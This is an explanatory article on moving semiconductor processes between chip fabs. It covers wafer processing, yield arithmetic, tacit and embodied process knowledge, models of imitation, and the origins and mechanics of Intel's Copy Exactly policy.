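# Semiconductor Fab Transfers, Intel's Copy Exactly Policy and Process Know-How

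## What a chip factory does and what it means to move a process

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. It runs a process, which is a long, fixed sequence of steps. Each step has its own machine, called a tool, and its own written settings, called a recipe. Chipmakers give each generation of process, or node, a name such as 0.25 micron, 3 nm or 18A. These names originally referred to a real dimension on the chip, but now they correspond only loosely to the size of any feature.

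A company that wants more chips than one fab can make has to get the same process working in a second fab, which is called a transfer. Transfers have often gone badly. Chao and Splinter, in *Intel Technology Journal Q4, 1998*, describe a drop in yield (the share of chips that work) so regular that Intel named it the "Intel U", after the shape of the curve of yield against time. Intel eventually responded with Copy Exactly, a policy of duplicating everything that might affect the process. The steps a wafer goes through help explain why Intel chose so blunt a rule.

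### One wafer from start to finish

The raw material is a wafer, a polished disc of nearly pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a guide for the Dutch lithography-machine maker ASML, describes the main operations. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material. Another tool spreads a light-sensitive coating, the resist, over the film. The wafer then enters a lithography machine, which uses ultraviolet light to project a reduced image of a mask (a plate carrying the pattern for one layer) onto the resist. With the usual kind of resist, the parts that the light hits become soluble and a developer washes them off, uncovering the film in the shape of the pattern. Etching with a reactive gas or a chemical bath then removes the uncovered film.

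Some layers also need implantation, in which a machine fires ions into the silicon to set how well a region conducts. If the surface is uneven, a polishing tool grinds it flat with a pad and an abrasive liquid, because a lithography machine cannot keep a bumpy surface in focus. Along the way, measurement tools check line widths, film thicknesses and overlay, which is how accurately a new layer sits on the one below. The cycle then repeats for the next layer.

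Even the mask differs from the chip designer's drawing. Light and chemistry distort fine shapes, so engineers alter the mask pattern so that it prints correctly. Li notes that their models for this use data from the machines and from test wafers.

The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. ASML's *How microchips are made* gives "hundreds", while Li, also writing for ASML, gives "thousands". In the BBC's *The US factory that lays bare the contradiction in Trump's policy*, Konstantinos Ninios, an engineer at the Arizona site of TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), says a wafer made with the advanced 4 nm process takes 3,000 to 4,000 steps.

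A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* reports that TSMC's 5 nm process has up to 14 EUV layers, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC's first 3 nm process has about 25. A chip can need more masks than it has layers because some layers take more than one exposure. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* reports that TSMC exposes some of the 3 nm EUV layers twice.

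These counts are probably a little low for the newest processes. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all began making 2 nm-class chips during 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. But newer processes aren't more complex in every part. Intel (2026) says that its 18A process needs up to 44% fewer masks and up to 42% fewer steps at two of the lowest signal-routing layers, which helps offset the extra metal layers 18A puts on the back of the chip.

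Some arithmetic shows what thousands of steps demand. Suppose a process has 3,500 steps, that each goes right 99.9% of the time, and that one failure ruins the chip. Only 3% of chips would survive. At 99.99% per step, about 70% would. (Real steps differ enormously in how much harm they can do, so this is an illustration and not a model of any fab.)

The sequence is also slow. Wafers spend roughly 12 weeks in the fab on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a 2021 account by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, cited in *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). An engineer who changes an early step may wait most of that time to see the effect on finished chips, which limits how many learning cycles (change something, run wafers, measure, decide) a fab can complete in a year.

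Hardly anyone touches a wafer during those weeks. ServeTheHome's *Intel Fab 52 in Chandler Arizona is Running 18A* (2025) describes a visit to an Intel volume fab, where robots run along ceiling tracks and use wires to lower sealed carriers of wafers to the tools. TSMC's Arizona fab has around 700 such carriers, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026). Plenty of people still work on the floor, many of them to maintain the machines.

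### Yield and defect density

One wafer holds from a few dozen to several thousand chips. Each chip is called a die until a saw cuts it from the wafer. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2024), a planning document by industry specialists, defines yield as the number of working dies divided by the number of potential dies on the wafer. The causes of lost yield it lists include scratches, misaligned layers, films of the wrong thickness, atoms that diffuse into the wrong places, and particles from the air, staff or tools.

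The simplest formula for yield treats all of these as points scattered at random over the wafer. Defect density, D, is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A die of area A then catches A × D of them on average. If the defects land independently of one another, the number on any one die follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a die catches none at all is

Y = exp(−A × D)

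With D at 0.1 per square centimetre, a die of 1 cm² yields about 90% and a die of 8 cm² about 45%. The large die suffers far more when D rises:

| Die area | Yield at D = 0.1 per cm² | Yield at D = 0.2 per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 82% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 20% |

The largest data-centre processors are close to eight square centimetres, which is about the most a standard lithography machine can expose in one shot. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 such dies. At the lower defect density 29 of them work, and at the higher one 13 do, for nearly the same manufacturing cost. A new fab with twice the defect density of the old one would therefore look passable to a maker of small phone chips but close to ruinous to a maker of large processors.

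The formula is approximate. Real defects tend to cluster, so large dies usually have somewhat higher yields than it predicts. It also covers only random defects. A systematic defect, such as a shape that prints badly wherever it appears, can ruin the same spot on every die, and cleaning will not help. The roadmap's method works layer by layer, because a particle does harm only if it lands where it can damage the circuit.

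A fab also cannot count all its defects directly. The roadmap puts the smallest particle that can ruin a circuit at about 3 nm, but the laser counters that monitor the fab's ultrapure water detect particles only down to about 20 nm and miss some even at that size. Engineers therefore have to infer some of the problems from chips that have already failed.

A second figure, line yield, is the share of wafers that reach the end of the line. Eugene Meieran of Intel, in the journal issue that Chao and Splinter introduce, lists both line yield and die yield at 40% in 1975, so a fab got 16 good dies for every 100 it started. For 1997 he gives 90% and 85%, or about 77 good dies per 100.

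### Development fabs, volume fabs and foundries

Those figures are for fabs in production, but a chipmaker normally creates a new process in a development fab, where engineers can change steps and use tools for experiments. Once the process works well enough, the company moves it to one or more volume fabs, which make chips in quantity. The yield ramp is the period in which a new process or fab climbs from low yield and low output to full production. It is expensive because the company is already paying for the whole factory but getting only a fraction of the chips.

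For this reason, reports of when a fab "started production" need careful reading. ServeTheHome saw Intel's 18A process running at Fab 52 in Arizona in 2025. Tom's Hardware says Intel was mass-producing 18A in November of that year, but on development lines in Oregon, "not production lines in Arizona". Both can be true, because a fab may run wafers for months before it accounts for much of a process's output. According to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024), chief executive C.C. Wei told investors that TSMC's first Arizona fab began with engineering wafers, which test the process, in April 2024.

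Development can also go wrong, even at the strongest company. SemiAnalysis reports that TSMC's first 3 nm process was hard to manufacture with good yields, and that its problems made TSMC miss its usual two-year interval between major nodes.

Some companies, including Intel and Samsung, both design and make chips. Others, such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, only design them and leave production to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The dominant foundry is TSMC, which began in 1987 at the urging of Taiwan's government and, according to the BBC, makes 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors. Rose Castanares, president of TSMC Arizona, says of its customers in ABC15's *Inside TSMC*, "it's their design and we manufacture for them." The foundry owns the manufacturing process, so a customer such as Nvidia can own a processor's complete design and still have no means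 of making it.

### Where knowledge of a process sits

What the foundry owns is harder to define than a design, which is a computer file. Part of it is recorded in recipes, equipment specifications, building drawings, control limits and maintenance procedures.

Part of a fab's process know-how is in its tools and buildings. Suppose two etching machines of the same model give slightly different results, and an engineer adjusts a valve on one until they match. The new valve setting keeps the wafers coming out right, even if nobody records it and no one in the building remembers it five years later.

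People hold another part of this knowledge, usually called tacit knowledge. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the classic account in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), starting from the idea that people know more than they can tell. Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it. In a fab, tacit knowledge is whatever staff can do or recognise but have not put into words, whether or not they could. A technician who has never written down how she tells a failing pump from a healthy one might manage it in an afternoon if asked, or she might find that she doesn't know how she does it.

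The last part consists of routines, such as who gets called when a measurement drifts, what one shift tells the next, and how much evidence someone needs before stopping the line. A routine can work even if no single employee understands all of it.

Embodied process knowledge is know-how held in tuned tools, buildings, people and routines rather than in documents. It is a wider term than tacit knowledge because it also includes details that nobody knows, such as the setting of an adjusted valve.

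TSMC's experience in Arizona gives some sense of how much a process depends on people's know-how rather than documents. Castanares told ABC15 that local hires would need "a couple of years" to learn how to troubleshoot, and that several hundred staff from Taiwan were on site to install equipment and train them. TSMC has all of its own documents, so missing documentation can't explain the two years. But one of the first Arizona engineers says that he and the colleagues who went to Taiwan with him were new to the industry, and any factory has to train beginners. The two years are therefore a rough upper bound on the time needed to learn what is specific to the process, and they are a single executive's estimate.

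### Three kinds of transfer

How much of this knowledge can travel depends on who is receiving the process.

A company that moves a process to its own new site can order the same tools, put up a near-identical building, train new staff at the old fab and send experienced staff to the new one. TSMC has done all of this. The BBC calls its Arizona factories "almost a carbon copy" of those in Taiwan, and one Arizona engineer trained in Taiwan for over a year. When the new fab gives odd results, its engineers can also compare their wafers and machines with those at the original fab.

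When the owner of a process helps transfer it to another company, for instance under a licence, the receiver usually gets the documents and a period of support from the owner's engineers. But the receiver may already have its own building, tools and habits, and the owner has commercial reasons to hold things back from a possible competitor.

A company that wants to copy another company's process without its help has to piece it together from outside sources. It can buy many of the same tools from the same suppliers, if export controls allow. It can read patents, cut open finished chips and examine them under a microscope, and hire the owner's former employees. It may also get the owner's documents, possibly by theft. But it has no access to the original fab, so when its own wafers fail, it can't compare its process with the original.

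Documents are the only part of a process that crosses all of these boundaries easily, since they can be copied for free without losing any information. How soon a newcomer can make good chips depends on how much of a working process the documents contain. If they contain nearly everything, a newcomer with the files, the tools and enough money should be making good chips soon after the machines are running. If they contain much less, the newcomer must rediscover the rest, and each wafer takes 12 weeks or more to make.

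## Why a written recipe does not fix the result

What happens to a wafer depends on the recipe, but also on the individual machine, the building, the steps the wafer has already been through and the people who maintain the equipment, so two fabs can run the same recipe and get different chips. Most of the differences between fabs are tiny, but a chip process has so many steps that they can still ruin it.

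### Small losses over many steps

Losses multiply from step to step. If a process has 1,000 steps and each goes right 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips work. At 99.99% per step, about 90% work.

These losses are hard to see at any one step. Suppose every step in a new fab fails 2 times in 10,000 instead of once. Yield drops from 90% to 82%, which the company will notice. But an engineer who inspects 10,000 chips after one step should expect two failures instead of the old fab's one, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

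The final yield doesn't show where the loss is, either. If 999 steps are as good as the original's and one step fails 10% of the time, yield comes out at 81%, nearly the same as when every step is slightly worse. In one case the fab needs to fix a machine, and in the other it probably has a problem that affects the whole building. (Engineers are rarely quite this blind, because they can also see which electrical test a chip failed and where on the wafer the dead chips are.)

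### Influences that engineers used to ignore

In the journal issue that Chao and Splinter introduce, Chris McDonald of Intel lists several influences that engineers had once thought too small to matter but that had become important by 1998. They include barometric pressure, the temperature of the ultrapure water that rinses the wafers, how often technicians service a tool, and how well they do it. The last two are hard to measure. He also says that the length of the hose cooling an electrode (a metal part that carries electric power into the tool) had a "catastrophic effect".

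McDonald doesn't explain how these effects work, but some have likely physical causes. Certain furnaces grow an oxide film on silicon at the pressure of the surrounding air. Higher pressure supplies more oxygen, which makes the film grow faster, so the same time and temperature give a slightly thicker film on a high-pressure day. Altitude affects air pressure much more than weather does. At 1,600 metres, roughly the altitude of Intel's site in New Mexico, the pressure is about a sixth lower than at sea level. A longer hose resists the flow of coolant more, so the electrode could run warmer with every setting unchanged.

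The chemistry of the air can also affect the result. Many fine patterns use a resist that releases an acid where light hits it, and traces of ammonia can neutralise that acid before the wafer is developed. Ammonia is a gas, so it passes through filters that stop particles. Vibration at the site can matter too. A lithography machine has to position each layer to within a few nanometres, and a badly mounted pump nearby can disturb it.

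McDonald gives no measurements for the influences he names, and he was arguing for a policy of copying everything. His list is good evidence that these influences sometimes matter, but it doesn't show how often.

### Two chambers of the same model

Even inside one fab, the same recipe doesn't always give the same result. Most etching and deposition happens in sealed chambers, and a busy fab has several chambers for the same step. Their flow meters have slightly different errors, and their parts wear at different rates. A chamber's behavior also depends on its recent history, because residue from earlier wafers builds up on the walls and changes the chemistry of the gas. Technicians clean the chamber and then run dummy wafers to return the walls to their usual state.

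If a wafer goes through 20 etching steps, and any of four chambers can do each step, the wafer can take about a trillion possible routes (4 to the power of 20). Fabs put a lot of work into matching their chambers so that the route hardly matters, for example by giving each chamber its own small corrections.

These corrections can make a copied recipe wrong. Suppose the flow meter on one chamber reads 2% too high. An engineer notices that the etch is slow and raises the setting by 2%, which fixes the problem. If a new fab copies the corrected setting into a chamber with an accurate meter, it gets 2% too much gas. Unless someone wrote down why the engineer raised the setting, the documents contain no sign of the mistake.

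### When steps depend on one another

Beyond these individual causes, McDonald's larger worry is that each step can affect many others and that a single property of the finished chip may depend on many inputs. His example is a metal or insulating layer, which by then was often a stack of several materials, so engineers had to consider the stress and adhesion between them.

Suppose an etch runs long enough to clear a film up to 3% thicker than intended. A film that is 2% too thick does no harm on its own, and neither does an etch that is 2% slow. Together they leave a little film at the bottom of the hole, and the connection that should form there fails. An engineer who checks the two steps separately may find nothing wrong with either.

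McDonald claims that the experimentation needed to find a problem grows "as a power function of the number of variables involved". If a new fab has made 10 changes, there are 45 pairs that might be interacting, and with 20 changes there are 190. The number of possible groups of three rises from 120 to 1,140. McDonald doesn't give an exponent or any data, so the claim is best read as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb.

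In practice, no one tests every combination. If a single change caused the problem, engineers can undo half the changes, see whether the problem goes away, and repeat the process on the half that contains the cause. That takes five rounds for 20 changes. They can also run a screening experiment, which alters many variables at once in a planned pattern and can screen 11 variables in 12 runs if interactions are weak. The search may therefore take far fewer tests than McDonald's rule implies, provided the cause is simple and is on the engineers' list of possible causes.

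The second condition is often harder to meet. Roger Bohn, a researcher on manufacturing, points out in *Measuring and Managing Technological Knowledge* (1994) that a screening experiment can only include variables that people already know how to control. An engineer who has never thought about the cooling hose won't vary its length. Eugene Meieran, in the same Intel journal issue, says that a single experiment in a working fab could also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the fault only shows up in finished chips, five rounds of experiments at 12 weeks each take more than a year.

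### Rivkin's model of copying

How much a copying error reduces performance depends on how strongly the parts of a system interact. Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of complex strategies*, built a simple model of this in which a company's strategy consists of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice's contribution to performance depends on the choice itself and on K of the others. The choices are independent when K is zero, while at the maximum K of N − 1, changing any one of them affects the contributions of all the rest. Rivkin leaves out the usual barriers to imitation, such as scarce resources and threats from the incumbent, so only complexity makes copying hard in the model.

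Here is a small version with ten choices. In the original company every choice contributes 10 points, for a total of 100. If a copier gets a choice wrong, every contribution that depends on it changes to a random value that averages 5. The expected scores are:

| Each contribution depends on | Score with one error | Score with two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Its own choice only | 95 | 90 |
| Its own choice and three others | 80 | 67 |
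| All ten choices | 50 | 50 |

In the bottom row, a copier who gets nine choices out of ten right does no better than someone who chose at random.

The copier could instead start with its own settings and improve them one at a time, but Rivkin finds that interactions undermine this as well. Suppose an etch works very well at high pressure and high power, tolerably when both are low, and badly when one is high and the other low. If an engineer starts with both low, raising either one alone makes the etch worse. She will probably leave both low, and the fab will keep a mediocre process instead of the much better one.

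A chip fab is probably closer to the middle row than the bottom row, although a newcomer doesn't know which steps are connected. Engineers design processes with some tolerance, like the 3% in the etching example, so most small errors do no harm. A process also divides partly into modules. Bohn (2005) argues in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing* that separate toolmaking companies can exist only where the web of causes splits into parts, so that the toolmaker doesn't need to know everything the user does. The chip industry has such companies, including ASML.

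Rivkin's follow-up, *Reproducing Knowledge* (2001), compares a company copying its own strategy with a rival copying it. In the simulations, both can copy a simple strategy and both struggle with a very intricate one. The owner's advantage is largest at moderate complexity, as long as the owner has better information than the rival about the original. Rivkin modelled strategies rather than manufacturing, so the result applies to fabs only by analogy. Chipmakers can copy their own fabs, so chip processes are presumably not at the intricate extreme. If they are moderately complex, access to the original fab should help a great deal.

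### Four gaps in a recipe

The information a newcomer lacks can be missing for different reasons:

- Someone at the original fab knew it but didn't write it down.
- People suspected that it mattered, but nobody measured it.
- Nobody knew that it mattered.
- It lies in the skill of people who can do the job but can't fully explain how.

Bohn's 1994 paper offers a way to describe how much a company knows about any one variable. It has eight stages, shown here with rinse-water temperature as an example:

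| Stage | What the fab knows or can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Complete ignorance | Nobody suspects that the temperature matters, and its effects look like bad luck |
| 2. Awareness | Engineers suspect that it matters but can't yet measure it usefully |
| 3. Measure | A sensor records the temperature, but nobody controls it |
| 4. Control of the mean | A heater keeps the average on target, with a lot of variation |
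| 5. Process capability | The temperature stays within a narrow range |
| 6. Process characterization | Engineers know how much a small change in temperature affects the result |
| 7. Know why | They have a scientific model of the effect |
| 8. Complete knowledge | They can predict the effect under all conditions |

A variable that nobody knows about is at stage 1, and one that is suspected but unmeasured is at stage 2. Facts that the fab knows but hasn't written down can be at almost any stage. Skill is harder to place on the scale, because a good technician may keep a variable steady without being able to name it.

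In his 2005 work Bohn replaces this list with two scales, one for how well people control a variable and another for how well they understand its effect on something else. The two scales suit a fab better, because a fab may hold its water temperature to within a fraction of a degree without anyone knowing whether this is necessary. Bohn also separates how much people know about a step from how rigidly they specify it. A detailed recipe is poor evidence of how much a company knows, because the company can write one for a step it barely understands, although that step won't run well.

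Chip companies begin production with a lot still to learn. According to Bohn's 1994 paper, they routinely raise yields from below 40% to above 80% over several years, with very little new capital investment. The gains come from changed procedures, adjusted controls and different material recipes, which engineers would have used from the start if they had known about them. Other industries may be no further along. Alstete (2007), in *An assessment of knowledge growth stages in organizations*, asked employees of 50 companies to place their employers on Bohn's scale, and the answers fell between stages 3 and 4. But these employees were grading their own companies, and a single grade for a whole company can't mean much because Bohn designed the scale for individual variables.

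### Problems that appear only in use

A neighbouring industry provides some evidence on why information goes missing. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One checked dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed components on the dots. Factory staff had run into 27 problems serious enough to merit repair, 22 of which had surprised both users and developers. For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre asked whether the information that would have prevented it existed when the developers designed the machine.

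| Where the information was at the time of design | Problems |
|---|---|
| In the factory, but the developers didn't know it | 5 |
| Known to the developers, who didn't use it | 10 |
| Nowhere yet: users of the machine created it later | 5 |
| Nowhere yet: engineers working on other parts of production created it later | 2 |

In one of the first five problems, the placing machine's camera sometimes failed on light yellow boards. The factory staff knew that board colours varied, but they had given the developers only green samples. Neither group thought to bring up colour, although the staff could have explained the variation in one sentence.

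The ten problems in the next row are more worrying for anyone relying on documents. The developers knew, for instance, that components would sit on dabs of solder paste, but in the laboratory they used adhesive tape instead to avoid having to comply with rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the dabs were firm enough to push components sideways. A better document would not have helped, because the developers already knew about the solder.

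In another case, engineers made the plastic coating on the boards slightly thinner to solve an unrelated problem. The checking machine measured height by bouncing a laser off the coating. The thinner coating let more of the light through to the metal underneath, which made the measurements unreliable. A fab that changes a film for a good reason can similarly make measurements unreliable several steps later.

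These machines are far simpler than a wafer fab, and there were only two of them. The study also counted only problems whose cause had already been found, which probably leaves out the hardest ones. However, most of the mismatches present from the start were found within a month of installation. Faults may take longer to find in a fab, because they appear quickly in a circuit board but can take months to appear in a wafer.

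### What documents and sensors could fix

Better documentation should help most with things people know but haven't written down. A company can photograph every pipe, record the reason for every changed setting and ask technicians what they do differently from the manual. This is tedious but not especially hard. However, a factory contains an almost unlimited number of facts, and some don't look important until something goes wrong, as with the board colour and the failed camera. A complete description of the factory could have supplied missing information for only five of the 22 surprises.

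Engineers can measure a variable they suspect but have never measured if a good enough sensor exists, which is not the case for the smallest particles in ultrapure water. A reading from the new fab is useful mainly in comparison with one from the old fab. If rinse water in the new fab is at 23.4 °C, engineers still need to know its temperature in the fab that made good chips. The owner can put the same sensor in both fabs, but a rival has no access to the old one.

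Skill is harder to move, but over time it can be put into writing or software. Bohn describes how experienced machinists in gun factories decided when to adjust a machine by listening to the cutting and looking at the shapes of the metal shavings. By the late 20th century, computer programs controlled the cutting in the most advanced factories, and companies could move their methods elsewhere with little effort and no meetings in person. This change took about two centuries, during which the basic idea of a gun hardly changed, whereas a new chip process brings new variables every few years. Much more of the skill should therefore be in writing or software for an old node than for the newest one.

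People have to pass on directly what a written recipe leaves out. Moriya and Benton (2008), in *Knowledge sharing and creation in the semiconductor equipment industry*, say that sharing key knowledge is slow and sometimes impossible even among engineers developing the same product, and that it gets harder when more than one organisation is involved. Moriya worked for Tokyo Electron, a toolmaker that has to share such knowledge with its customers.

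The remaining variables are the ones nobody knew about, so no one can write them down or choose a sensor for them. A fab can record thousands of readings in case one proves useful, which helps engineers look back for whatever changed when the yield fell. But at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 irrelevant readings will appear to be related to yield, so engineers still have to test each apparent cause with an experiment.

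Von Hippel and Tyre list ways to avoid such surprises, including more realistic trials, experienced engineers, parts already proven in use and designs that tolerate more variation. All of them cost money, and none prevents every surprise. A company that owns the original fab can also duplicate details without first finding out whether they matter. If it installs the same hose, cut to the same length, the new electrode gets the same cooling even if no one at either fab has considered the hose's effect.

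## How Copy Exactly works

For years, engineers tried to improve the process during transfers and usually made it worse. Intel then began copying details whose effects it did not understand, such as the length of a hose.

### The Intel U

By the 1980s, the drop in yield at each transfer, known as the Intel U, had become a serious handicap. According to Chao and Splinter, Intel's competitors had higher yields and got new processes into volume production faster.

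Part of the trouble was that everyone who received a process changed it. Gerhard Parker, who took charge of Intel's technology development in 1977, describes the routine in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Gerhard “Gerry” Parker* (2016). A small development group wrote out a process and made sure it more or less worked. Manufacturing engineers then adjusted it, and the factory's own engineers usually adjusted it again. Parker says the factory reached good yields after about 100,000 wafers. When a second factory received the same process, it started again with low yields and needed another 100,000 wafers.

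Parker was probably using round numbers to make a point, but they give an idea of how many chips are lost while yield improves. Suppose yield climbs steadily from 40% to 80% over 100,000 wafers and each wafer has room for 200 dies. The fab then makes 4 million fewer good chips than it would have made at 80% throughout, and a second fab that repeats the climb from 40% loses another 4 million.

The engineers had sensible reasons for making changes. McDonald, in his journal article on Copy Exactly, points out that every transfer required a long round of tests to prove the product's quality and reliability. Since Intel had to run the tests anyway, it seemed a good time to bring in a newer tool, another supplier or a better recipe. A factory that already ran a different process would also alter the new one to suit its existing equipment, and some factories switched to a different wafer size at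 the same time. These changes were tolerable at the 1.5-micron node because a process had few enough variables that engineers could usually trace a problem.

At the 1.0-micron node it worked less well. The first production factory was new, and its yields at the start roughly matched the development line's. Their yields diverged around the end of the second year because the development engineers were working on yield while the factory was concentrating on volume. Two more factories, which already made other products, changed many of the tools and steps when they took on the process. Task forces spent several months helping them catch up, but by then the first factory had moved further ahead. McDonald concludes that every factory had gone through the same learning curve separately.

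A more obvious failure came at the 0.8-micron node, when a new factory and a new product both started three months late while engineers solved a reliability problem. Yields took about a year to become equal. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, another account from inside Intel, Gasser (1998) also blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output when the company transferred its 1-micron technology.

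### Where the policy came from

Craig Barrett, who ran Intel's manufacturing in the mid-1980s and later became chief executive, describes how he imposed the policy in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009). By his account, Intel had about half a dozen large plants that were supposed to run the same technology but had different equipment and recipes. Moving a product from one plant to another was almost impossible, and no plant manager wanted to give up control. Barrett called a meeting of 21 senior manufacturing executives and told them that every factory would now use the same equipment and recipes. When one of them asked whether they would get to vote on it, Barrett replied that they would, but that he had 22 votes.

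He told this story more than 20 years after the event and did not date the meeting. The best outside history is by Lécuyer (2019), in *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*, who says that Barrett took over all of Intel's wafer fabs in January 1985 and the rest of manufacturing six months later. The contents list of an earlier interview, the Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Craig R. Barrett* (2006), has the origins of Copy Exactly between his rise to senior vice president in 1984 and his promotion to executive vice president in 1987. TechInsights' *Craig Barrett*, a summary of yet another interview, also places it in the mid-1980s. (It adds that Intel had a word for what went wrong, "refsnart", which is "transfer" spelled backward.)

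Other accounts give later dates. Lécuyer writes that the policy took shape in the late 1980s. McDonald says Intel developed it for the 0.5-micron node, and the earliest document he cites with the policy's name in its title is an internal plan from February 1992.

These dates are fairly consistent if the idea is older than the formal system. Parker had been pushing for common equipment and materials since soon after 1977. When two of his development groups wanted to use different resists, he put them in a room and gave them two hours to choose one, after which he would toss a coin. Barrett then extended the principle from development groups to whole factories. Intel added the detailed tests, forms and committees around 1991 or 1992, when it was preparing the 0.5-micron transfers.

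Intel also needed a process worth copying. Until the 1980s its development engineers had worked directly on the manufacturing lines, which made transfers quick. According to Lécuyer, this stopped working when demand surged in 1983 and development and production both wanted the same tools. Development engineers got less time on the machines and handed over processes that were not ready. When Intel stopped making DRAM memory chips, Parker and a colleague, Richard Pashley, proposed turning its Oregon memory fab into a development fab for microprocessors. The fab would use each new process to make chips in substantial quantities until yields were high and the process was under control, and only then transfer it to a volume fab.

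Lécuyer also describes what looks like an intermediate stage, the transfer of the process for Intel's 486 processor from Oregon to a volume fab called Fab 9. He quotes an Intel engineering manager who says that Fab 9 bought the same tools with the same options and even matched the length of the connections to every valve and water pipe. But Intel made the first 486 chips on a 1-micron process, and McDonald uses the 1-micron node as his example of the old method. Either the copying was less thorough than the manager remembers, or McDonald's example already included much of it.

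### The rule and the pump

As McDonald states the rule, engineers must copy "everything which might affect the process, or how it is run", down to the finest detail. They can depart from the original only if an exact copy is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming competitive benefit. European mains electricity is an example of the first exception, because its voltage and frequency differ from those in the United States. McDonald gives no example of the second.

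Copy Exactly required engineers to keep any detail that might matter, even if nobody could say how. Under the old approach, they could change a detail unless someone had a reason to think it mattered.

Engineers kept looking for loopholes, so Intel circulated a list of questions and answers. In one, an engineer asks whether he can use a different pump, with fewer bends in its vacuum line, if he makes sure the chamber pressure is the same. The answer is no. McDonald's reason is that the two arrangements might give the same result under ideal conditions, but only an exact copy guarantees the same result while the pressure is changing, in a different environment, or when the equipment is old.

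A simple model of a vacuum system shows how this could happen. The rate at which gas leaves the chamber depends on both the pump and the pipe, and their resistances add up:

1/S = 1/P + 1/C

Here P is the speed of the pump, C is how easily gas flows through the pipe, and S is the pumping speed at the chamber. Suppose the original fab has a pump with P = 100 litres per second and a pipe with several bends, so that C is also 100. Then S is 50. The new fab has a straighter pipe with C = 200, so a smaller pump with P = 67 gives the same S and, for the same flow of gas, the same pressure. The pressure gauges in the two fabs will therefore match on the first day.

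Suppose both pumps wear and lose 20% of their speed. The pressure rises by about 13% in the original fab and about 19% in the new one, because pressure in the new chamber depends more on the pump and less on the pipe. Most process chambers have a valve that adjusts itself to hold the pressure steady, so the wafers might not be affected for a long time. But the valve in the new fab would reach its limit sooner, and an engineer would have to explain a fault that had never occurred in the original fab.

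### Four levels of matching

Since identical machines can still behave differently, Intel also compared the new fab with the development fab at four levels:

| Level | What engineers compare | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical inputs | The energy and materials that reach the process chamber | Gas flow, temperature, pressure, radio-frequency power |
| 2. Step outputs | The result of a single step | Film thickness, electrical resistance, composition |
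| 3. Test structures | Simple devices that test a group of steps together | A capacitor that tests an oxide film, or a long winding metal line that stops conducting if it breaks anywhere |
| 4. Finished product | The characteristics of real chips | Speed, power use, yield |

Before Copy Exactly, Intel was usually satisfied if the finished product matched. At the first level of Copy Exactly, engineers copied each tool and its installation down to the diameter of the pipes, the number of bends, and the versions of the circuit boards and the software. They also measured the inputs against common standards instead of trusting the settings.

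A fab can move from one level to the next only if its measurements pass formal statistical tests. McDonald doesn't describe these tests, but some arithmetic shows why it helps to start with inputs and films rather than finished chips. Suppose a film's thickness varies by about 1% from wafer to wafer. If engineers measure 25 wafers in each fab, they have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.8% difference between the two averages. Now suppose they look only for defective chips, and a step ruins 2 chips in 10,000 in the new fab and 1 in 10,000 in the old one. They would need to examine about 235,000 chips from each fab to have the same chance of detecting that difference.

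If a measurement fails its test, engineers have to find and remove the cause. When they can't find it at that level, they go back to the previous level and look for an input that differs. McDonald says it is "vitally important" that they resist the temptation to adjust some other setting to make the measurement pass.

Suppose a deposition chamber in the new fab runs slightly hot, so that its film comes out 2% too thick. Engineers could correct the thickness by shortening the step by 2%, but the film would still form at the wrong temperature, and its internal stress might be different. If nobody measured stress, the fab would pass the second level with the fault undetected. The film might then crack several steps later, and the correct thickness reading would make the cause harder to find. The shorter step would also be a second difference between the fabs, so if someone later repaired the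 heater, the film would be too thin.

This ban presumably can't cover every adjustment. Fabs have to make small corrections to individual chambers to keep them consistent with one another, and correcting a known instrument error doesn't hide anything. McDonald objects to adjustments that make an unexplained difference disappear from the data.

### Keeping the fabs the same

Engineers at the development fab keep improving the process while others are copying it. If the new fab received those improvements months late, its staff would be comparing their wafers with a process that no longer existed. Intel therefore started change control before the transfer. Every approved change had to go into both the development and production lines within a week, or on a schedule managers had agreed to.

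Engineers at a volume fab could propose improvements, but they could not introduce them on their own. Lécuyer describes a company-wide Process Change Control Board of senior managers, engineers and technicians, which examined the justification for each proposal. Once the board had approved and documented a change, all the fabs made it at the same time and in the same way.

Intel also treated new equipment as a change. For the first tool of each type in a new fab, engineers inspected the installation and filled in an equipment difference form. They listed every difference from the original tool, the risk it might pose and their plan for handling it, and managers reviewed the form. Engineers from both sites also audited both lines during the transfer and for some time afterwards. Each audit report had to include a plan to correct every difference found.

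The two fabs also shared their specifications. McDonald insists that both used the same documents, on paper or on a computer, rather than separate copies. This removes a common source of error, because nobody has to remember to update the other site's version.

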